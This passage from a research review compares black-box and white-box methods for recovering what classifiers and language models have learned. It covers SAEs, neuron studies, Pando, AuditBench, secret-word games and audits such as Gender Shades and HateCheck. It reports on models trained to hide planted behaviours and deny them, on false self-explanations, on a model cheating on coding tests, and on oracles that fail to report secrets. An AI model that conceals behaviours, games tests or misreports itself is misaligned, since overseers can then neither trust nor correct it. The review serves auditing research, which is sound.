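Because the investigator chooses the number of features, the method can't determine how many categories the network has. With a short list of features, the fruit sorter might have one for red fruit. With a longer list, the same activations might give separate features for red strawberries and red cherries, even though the sorter's rule is the same.

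Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features include everything the network needs. One test is to replace the real activations with the reconstruction and let the network continue from there. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The discarded part of h clearly contained something the model needed. Like a probe, an SAE describes what the activations contain, but testing whether the output depends on a feature requires an intervention.

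### Do single neurons carry single concepts?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. This is possible because a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If networks store concepts this way, studying neurons one at a time is the wrong approach.

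Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread this evidence, some of which he had helped to find. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The disjunction problem arises again here, inside the network, because "cat face or car front" and "V shape" fit the same pictures. Showing the network a V shape that belongs to neither a cat nor a car would distinguish the two descriptions. This test is a behavioural probe, although reading the neuron requires white-box access.

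Cammarata also describes neurons that respond to a wider range of inputs as training proceeds. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

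He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one thing, and on how weak an activation has to be before the investigator ignores it. For a neuron i with activation aᵢ(x), the closest thing to an extension is the set

{x : aᵢ(x) > t}

for some threshold t. With a high t, one neuron in Qwen responds to the Titanic. With a lower t, the set grows to include other voyages and steam engines. Unlike a hard label, a neuron has no definite boundary until someone chooses t, so two careful investigators could count its categories differently without disagreeing about any measurement.

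In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe neurons by what they do instead of what activates them. In the language models they studied, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to this stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron seems to mix software with scripture when described by its inputs, even though its output has one simple function.

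Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits with Cammarata's view but measures something different. A neuron that adds "John" in many unrelated contexts easily passes their test, but an investigator who sorted texts by whether they activated the neuron would find a very mixed category.

Shone and Dunlap also found that changing one neuron is rarely enough to make a model get a fact wrong. Many neurons were involved, and they generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that adding a neuron's output vector steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, which is evidence that these vectors have real effects.

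In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) put the claim about neurons in a form that is easier to test. They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Descriptions that are too broad can pass this test fairly easily. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would also do well, because random text rarely mentions other western places, such as Utah. In a stricter test, the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

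They also found that few neurons matter at any one time. The model sends each token to a few groups of neurons, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, which weakens one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs.

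But a small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 series, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear meaning, nobody could explain a single prediction by listing them. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share kept under the original rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. These counts do not test the 90% figure.

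Other critics doubt how much follows from the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers study different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers who study the residual stream would still need probes or SAEs to untangle it.

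Evidence from late 2026 suggests that single neurons are much more useful than they seemed a few years earlier. But it doesn't provide a natural unit for counting internal categories, because the count still depends on the threshold and on whether the investigator groups by inputs or outputs.

### Same outputs, different internals

Swapping two neurons changes a network's internals in a trivial way. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe much deeper differences. They studied small networks that draw a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They trained other networks to draw the same pictures using the usual method of gradual error correction.

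The networks produced almost identical outputs but were organised differently inside. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, single weights controlled meaningful changes, such as opening the mouth. In the trained network, changing a single weight tended to distort several parts of the skull at once. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and argue that it may make a network worse at generalising and at learning new things.

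No set of coordinates could reveal this difference, because querying every pixel only yields the picture, which is the same for both networks. In extension, they have learned the same thing. Their outputs differ only when someone changes the weights and compares the altered networks. Fodor's test for whether a response to a cow in the dark is a mistake also needed this kind of comparison. A white-box method that finds a tidy unit for "mouth" in one network therefore gives no reason to expect such a unit in another that behaves identically. The examples are a handful of tiny networks that each draw one picture, though. A large classifier trained on millions of photographs would benefit more from reusing its parts, so it is uncertain how far the result extends.

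Networks can also do a lot of processing that their outputs don't show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models have a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. By measuring and changing these representations, the researchers found reasoning that didn't appear in the models' output. This is another reason to be careful with free-text explanations in black-box work, since a model may leave out a step it could have reported and may be unable to report most of its processing.

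Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Biases*, warn about the opposite error of trusting the activations too much. They discuss networks trained to compute a simple feature and a complicated one. The networks computed both equally well, but the simple feature accounted for much more of the variation in the activations.

Suppose redness and ripeness vary independently and by equal amounts. One layer of the fruit sorter stores three times the redness in one neuron and the ripeness in another. The next layer multiplies the first neuron by 1/3 and the second by 1, so the two cues influence the label equally. Redness nevertheless accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance in the layer. A summary that kept only the largest pattern would lose just 10% of the variance, but it would leave out ripeness, which has half of the influence on the label. Training an SAE creates a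 similar bias because it penalises reconstruction errors by their size. The same bias affects similarity maps based on activations, and it may be one reason why Du and colleagues' maps matched the models' odd-one-out choices so loosely. A cue experiment on the sorter would find equal effects for redness and ripeness because it measures them at the output.

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them. A system using it could sort fruit perfectly, but its internal states would look like noise to anyone without the key. A behavioural probe would work as well on this system as on any other sorter.

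## Comparing both approaches on models whose rule is known

Nobody can look up the rule that an ordinary classifier has learned. If one investigator concludes that the fruit sorter uses redness and another concludes that it uses ripeness, they can only argue about the evidence. Researchers get around this by planting a rule in a model and testing which methods recover it. They often call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

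A fair comparison also gives both investigators the same queries. Suppose one sees the labels of ten fruits, while the other sees fifty labels and the sorter's gradients. If the second does better, the forty extra labels may be the whole reason. The comparison must also control the model's explanations of itself to avoid the elicitation confounder.

### A rule hidden among ten fields

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to meet both requirements. It consists of 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which they trained to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model reads ten fields describing a car, such as brand, colour, price and horsepower, and answers whether to buy it. The other two scenarios concern films and policy violations.

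Each rule is a decision tree, which works like a flow chart. A tree with two fields might check whether the car costs more than $50,000 and then check its colour, giving "yes" for cheap black cars and expensive white ones. The trees use between one and four of the ten fields, and a tree with d fields has 2^d end points. Zhong and colleagues kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

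A third of the models also learned to give a truthful reason for each answer, naming fields that the rule had used. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a different tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest were trained only on the answers.

The investigator was another language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten random descriptions with the model's answers and wrote the rule that seemed to fit. A separate model applied this rule to 90 new descriptions, and the score was the share of predictions that matched the real answers. Every version of the investigator received the same ten examples, plus at most one other kind of evidence about them.

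| Evidence besides the ten examples | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
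| None, but a program searches for trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching modifies the gradient calculation. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations into word predictions, as if the network had stopped there. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another.

When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked better than any white-box tool. When they were false, the investigator did slightly worse than if it had ignored them. The harm was probably small because ten labels are usually enough to expose a false rule. A complete rule based on irrelevant fields matches each label about half the time, so it fits all ten about once in 1,024 times. The investigator still mentioned the false fields 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

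Zhong and colleagues trained the truthful explanations to match the rule, so the 81.8% measures how useful a truthful explanation is, not how often models give one. Models without this training mostly gave empty or invented reasons, and these reasons raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. A black-box investigator has good reason to ask for an explanation, but should treat it as a guess and check it against labels.

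Among the white-box tools, only the gradient methods helped. Relevance patching added 3.7 to 6.4 points over using the examples alone. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never added more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes lowered the result by two points.

The last row of the table comes from a program that generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without any internal readings, it achieved about half of relevance patching's gain in two groups of models and nearly all of it in the third. Some of the information that relevance patching supplied may therefore have already been in the labels, where GPT-5.1 failed to extract it. But the program relies on the rule being a tree, which an investigator of a natural classifier would not know.

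Accuracy fell sharply for rules with more fields. For one-field rules, the examples alone gave 94.4% and relevance patching 96.6%. For four-field rules, the figures were 57.2% and 60.8%, not far above chance. Ten examples are too few to determine a four-field rule. Its tree has 16 end points, and if all are equally likely, ten random descriptions reach only 7.6 of them on average. Even an investigator who knew every field and threshold would have to guess at the rest, and would be right about 74% of the time overall.

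Relevance patching was better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the full rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each written rule with F1, which combines precision and coverage. For four-field rules without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%. It helped most when labels were scarce. With three examples, it raised accuracy by about ten points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. The gap narrowed as the number of examples grew, as the limit on internal readings would suggest.

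### Which field is present and which field matters

Zhong and colleagues also looked into why most of the tools failed. They used each tool on 80 of the car models to score the five fields that have only two possible values, such as brand (Toyota or BMW) and interior (leather or cloth). They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from three sources.

| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses the field |
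|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, weighted by gradients | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An investigator looking for the rule needs the last column. A tool with a high figure in the first column might score "brand" above "interior" in every model, including those whose rules ignore the brand. Such a tool correctly indicates that the network is processing a brand, but the investigator can already see that from the description. The activation probe that found ripeness in a redness sorter had the same defect. Gradients do better because they measure each field's effect on the answer.

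These results cover one way of using each tool. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made sparse autoencoders, trained on Gemma before anyone planted a rule in it. Autoencoders trained on the altered models might have found more. Gemma 2 2B is also small, and the rules refer to fields named in the input, whereas a natural classifier may depend on something no field describes, such as the sheen of a fruit.

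### Choosing thousands of queries

The random queries are another limit of Pando, because a real investigator can choose each input in the light of earlier answers. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, allowed this, and also used ordinary classifiers instead of language models. They trained eight models on records from a trial of stroke patients to predict either death, or death or dependency, from 25 facts such as age and blood pressure. They then made three flawed copies of each model by changing its log-odds:

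f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

One type of flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds for a subgroup of patients, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor. The last type added a sudden jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times. It could write code that submitted any number of invented patients, but it received only the models' predictions and was given no hint that anyone had planted a flaw. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also wrote a simple program to look for these types of flaw, and it found all 24, so the language model is mainly useful to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for.

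GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the model, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real that was too small to pass, but 15% of all the checked reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. An investigator who still has access to the system can manage false reports by testing each one with a few more queries.

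Liu and Yang repeated the exercise on the two unaltered neural networks, this time giving GPT-6 Astra access to the weights. It wrote a formula to imitate each network, and the formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% when it used queries alone. The test was small, with only two networks and no planted flaws, but there is little reason to expect a large gap when a system has 25 inputs and returns exact scores for unlimited queries.

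The flaws were also easy to encounter because the altered subgroups contained between 6% and 13% of patients, so any ordinary sample would have included some of them. Sampling would probably miss a flaw that affected one combination of facts in a billion, as with the sorter's single ripe combination.

### Hidden behaviours

The largest comparison on language models concerns behaviours instead of categories. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set the task of finding out what was odd about a model. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, using four training methods for each, which gave 56 models. One model always flatters the user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Further training taught the models not to admit the behaviour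 when asked.

A model that flatters only Anthropic researchers has to distinguish them from other users, so it has learned a category, whereas flattering everyone doesn't require sorting inputs into classes. To discover this category, an investigator has to submit a message from an Anthropic researcher, just as an investigator of the fruit sorter has to think of the green apple. The same search problems therefore arise with classifiers, though the success rates probably don't carry over.

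The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and submitted ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With plain chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied inputs and return all the outputs. When the investigator had the same technique without the helper, it did no better than with plain chat, partly because it often didn't use the technique. The improvement seems to have come from the variety of inputs.

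The white-box tools helped mainly with the easier models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had received the weaker kind of training not to admit it. For these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9% with white-box tools. For models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training, it rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. After the stronger kind of training, white-box tools made results slightly worse for both groups. Black-box tools also helped little with the hardest group, where no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

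The white-box tools also lost their advantage after the training against admission. This result is worse for them than it may seem, because the training used examples of black-box questioning and so might have been expected to weaken black-box methods while leaving internal readings mostly intact.

However, AuditBench doesn't give black-box and white-box tools the same queries. Zhong and colleagues point out that it neither limits the number of queries nor controls what the models explain. The best black-box tool supplied a large batch of extra outputs, while some white-box tools supplied readings from 50 standard prompts. The comparison therefore shows which tools helped this investigator most, but not how much information the activations contained.

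In some cases the investigator had the relevant information but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It also occurred with black-box evidence. Summaries of conversations with another model described its growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the investigator mistook this for excessive agreeableness.

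A white-box tool could also provide a useful lead. One group of models expressed doubts about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With plain chat, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one model. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation raised the figure to 8 by indicating what to ask about. Two black-box tools raised it to 15.

### Secrets in use and secrets at rest

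An internal reading can reveal only what is in the activations at that moment. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

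The researchers made ten attempts to discover each word. Asking for it directly never worked. The logit lens found the word at least once for 35% of the models, or for 75% when it produced five candidates per attempt. The most successful method was having another language model read the hints and guess, which worked for 95%.

Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on this last result, because a model hiding an objective would not give hints about it. The result seems more relevant to classifiers, because a classifier has to output labels and every label is a hint about the learned category.

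A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two other kinds of secret. One model followed a coded instruction that it refused to reveal, and another gave advice suited to a woman or a man while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model tried to guess each secret, with or without evidence from one of the tools.

The models needed their secrets to answer ordinary requests, and readings from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders usually improved guesses about those secrets. When someone asked about the secret directly, a model could refuse without using it, so the secret was only sometimes in the activations and white-box tools helped less. Black-box elicitation revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender in more than 90% of attempts, but no method worked well for the secret word in this test.

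An investigator with white-box access to the fruit sorter should therefore record its activations while it sorts fruit. If the sorter can also chat, activations recorded while it answers questions about its rule may not contain the rule.

### Readers that learn not to report

Some newer white-box tools are language models themselves. One is the activation oracle, which is trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, such as which word that model is hiding. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation, to make it a specialist, can backfire.

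Researchers trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, including "leaf" and "moon", and then trained an oracle on each copy. The effect was clearest for copies that were trained only on the guessing game and readily gave hints.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% |
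| A copy with the same secret | 35% |

Each oracle failed specifically on its own word. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe could still identify the secret from the oracle's own activations, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. On copies that refused to give hints, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

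One possible explanation is that the same secret is present in all of a specialist oracle's training activations, whatever the question and the correct answer. The secret then never helps the oracle answer correctly, and training may teach it to ignore the secret. Whatever the cause, the oracle's answer is another output from a trained system, so an investigator has to test it like any other explanation. Planted secrets are useful for this, but Bersia and Gaintseva's results suggest testing the oracle on the kind of secret that was present throughout its training, because success with other secrets gives false reassurance.

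### Asking follow-up questions

A model's answers about itself can be useful even if nobody takes them at face value. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used them to predict when a language model had made a mistake. After each answer, they asked about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded

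zⱼ = probability of "yes" to follow-up question j

They then trained a linear classifier on these numbers and a few other probabilities from the model's output to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The table compares this method with a linear classifier trained on the activations at the last token. The scores are for Llama 3 8B, and 0.5 again means guessing.

| Task | Follow-up questions | Activations |
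|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Spotting invented answers (HaluEval) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Common-sense questions (CS QA) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Detecting hate speech (DHate) | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The follow-up questions did better on four tasks and the activations on three. The activations did clearly better on hate speech detection, the task most like a classifier's work. With the larger model, Llama 3 70B, they scored 1.00 against 0.79 for the questions. Perhaps the activations contained information about the correct label that the model's answer didn't reflect, like the ripeness that the redness sorter doesn't use.

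This comparison is also uneven, because the black-box method used 50 extra queries for every answer while the white-box method read the activations at a single point. An investigator with white-box access could ask the follow-up questions too. The result matters most to investigators without that access, and they don't need exact probabilities. Estimating them from repeated answers lowered the score by less than 0.02 in one test. But the black-box method works better on some models than others, and for GPT-4o mini it scored only 0.68 on the factual questions and 0.71 on the questions about a passage.

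The answers to the follow-up questions don't have to be accurate self-reports. Sam and colleagues found that replacing the questions with unrelated text also gave useful, though generally worse, predictions. If a model tends to answer "yes" slightly less often after a mistake, the classifier can use that tendency whether or not the "yes" is true. The method can therefore flag answers that are probably wrong without showing what rule produced them.

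### Planted rules and natural ones

The most serious objection to all these comparisons is that a planted rule may be unlike a natural one. The fruit sorter learned about redness together with everything else, but researchers usually plant a rule in a finished model with a short extra round of training, which may leave unusual traces. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft of their second study, because they had not mixed ordinary conversations into the training of two of the models. The models' activations became biased towards the secrets, and the white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the hidden word.

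*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ease of reading a planted behaviour from a model's internals varied greatly with the training objective, the behaviour, the model's design and the way the training data was generated. Much of this variation remained among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to read, so the usual experiments may overstate how well white-box tools work.

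There is also evidence of an error in the opposite direction. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 of Pando's car models and planted the same rules again with a different training method. The original models had lost some of their general ability, scoring 85.7% as high as ordinary Gemma on a conversation test, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. Changes in measures of general quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement.

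Pando may therefore underrate the logit lens. But black-box methods also work poorly on a damaged model. When Wang and colleagues asked one of the original models to explain its decision, it gave no reason, while the retrained version gave one. Neither study shows that one approach would overtake the other on natural rules, and differences of a few percentage points are too small to rely on.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Six of the 13 failed. If an investigator finds nothing unusual in a model like these, part of the reason may be that the behaviour was never properly planted.

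The other main reply is that white-box tools may improve. Zhong and colleagues tested how far automation could improve the investigator by having an AI agent, Claude Code, redesign it through 78 experiments over about 25 hours. The best version reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, up from 80.7% with relevance patching, but found no new kind of internal evidence. This makes quick gains from adjusting existing tools seem unlikely, but it is weak evidence about tools that nobody has invented yet.

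Newer methods have had some success on AuditBench. The one in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* retrains a limited number of a model's parameters, and it worked on all seven models that passed the screening. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents another white-box method, which compares a model's weights before and after the extra training and keeps only the largest pattern in the difference. It did much better than earlier methods on models that learned from documents, but hardly helped with those that learned from conversations. A black-box method that compares the two models' output scores performed equally well.

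The weight comparison requires a copy of the model from just before someone planted the behaviour. An investigator of the fruit sorter could not expect to have one, because the sorter learned to use redness in the same training that taught it to sort fruit.

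## Audits of deployed classifiers

Outsiders who test a commercial classifier usually don't have its weights, its training data or an earlier version of the system, and nobody can tell them its true rule. But they know what the labels are supposed to mean, unlike someone investigating a classifier that outputs only "0" or "1". They can collect inputs whose labels people agree on, submit them and look for groups of inputs that the system misclassifies.

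### Gender Shades

In 2017 several companies sold programs that labelled a photographed face "male" or "female". *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of them, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test faces were poorly suited to the job; in the two that the paper examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

They therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the study merged into "lighter" and "darker". The labels for sex came from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. The table gives the share of each group that the classifiers mislabelled.

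| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. The printed numbers fit the group sizes only if they are shares of the people in each group.)

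Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the dataset but at least 61% of each system's errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show this disparity, and it would be higher on a dataset with few darker-skinned women.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. In this group, Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so by the 3/n rule zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%, which is still less than half the rate observed for darker-skinned women.

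The audit therefore established a large difference in outcomes that picture quality doesn't seem to explain. In two systems, the learned "male" category included about a third of the darker-skinned women in the test. The decision rule remained unknown, as it did in the study of race and X-rays. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the training data. To separate the effect of skin colour from these, an investigator would have to change only the skin colour in the same portrait.

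Part of the gap could also come from the score at which each company chose to switch the label from "male" to "female". A different threshold would have moved some errors from women to men, but the auditors could not try one because Microsoft and Face++ returned only hard labels, without scores. The audit's results also apply only to formal portraits and to the versions on sale in April and May 2017. The auditors expected more errors on everyday photographs, which they did not test.

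### Hateful statements and hostile words

Perspective, a service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic a text is. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed a test of Perspective and similar systems. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 29 kinds of statement. Eighteen kinds are hateful, and the other eleven are harmless but share words or phrasing with hateful statements. The table shows how often Perspective and a rival, SiftNinja, correctly classified statements of some of these kinds.

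| Kind of statement | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]" | hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| "[Group] lives do not matter" | hateful | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting a hateful statement to condemn it | harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed | harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| "I live with two [group]" | harmless | 84.1% | 100% |
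| Swearing at nobody in particular | harmless | 98.0% | 100% |

SiftNinja's good results on harmless statements mean little, because it labelled almost everything harmless and found only 9.0% of the hateful statements. Perspective found 89.5% of the hateful statements but correctly labelled only 48.2% of the harmless ones.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the systems relied to some extent on simple keyword rules. Perspective can't have relied only on a list of bad words, since it passed nearly all the harmless swearing and most neutral mentions of a group. A rule that flags hostile phrases close to the name of a group fits better, whether the sentence endorses the phrase or rejects it. But this rule doesn't cover "lives do not matter", which contains no openly hostile word. Perspective's treatment of slurs comes closest to a keyword rule. It labelled as hateful all 51 harmless sentences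 containing three of the reclaimed slurs, though it got 23 of 30 right for the other two.

The test showed that Perspective's "hateful" category wrongly included certain kinds of statement, at least in sentences of about nine words written for the purpose. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that one particular weakness is absent. They could not determine the cause of the errors from the outputs alone, but they suspected the training data, because two models they had trained with the same design but different data failed on different cases.

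### Dialect and the people who label

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, could investigate causes further because they started from the training data. They took two public collections of tweets labelled by paid workers, estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and trained a classifier on each collection. One classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English "offensive", compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction with classifiers trained on each of five Twitter collections.

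Sap and colleagues then asked new workers to label tweets. When the workers saw only the text, they said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. When they also saw the likely dialect, the share fell to 33.1%. At least part of the bias therefore seems to come from the people who label the examples, and a classifier that learns from those labels reproduces it.

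Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and an equivalent sentence in African American English at 95%. The second sentence contains "ass", so its higher score could reflect the mild swearing, the dialect or both. Jigsaw never documented who labelled Perspective's training examples or what instructions they had. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues call Perspective's disparities "measurable but not explicable".

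### Later audits of moderation systems

In *Lost in Moderation*, an earlier audit with the same first author, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, between March and August 2024. In one experiment they swapped a single word in a sentence, such as "gay", for the corresponding majority term. The version with "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people toxic, although half of them were harmless.

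Hartmann and colleagues found a likely source of such errors in HateXplain, a public collection of labelled posts. In that collection, 85% of the sentences containing one of the study's neutral words for a minority were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on data like this could easily learn the word itself as a spurious cue. It is not known whether the companies' training data had the same pattern.

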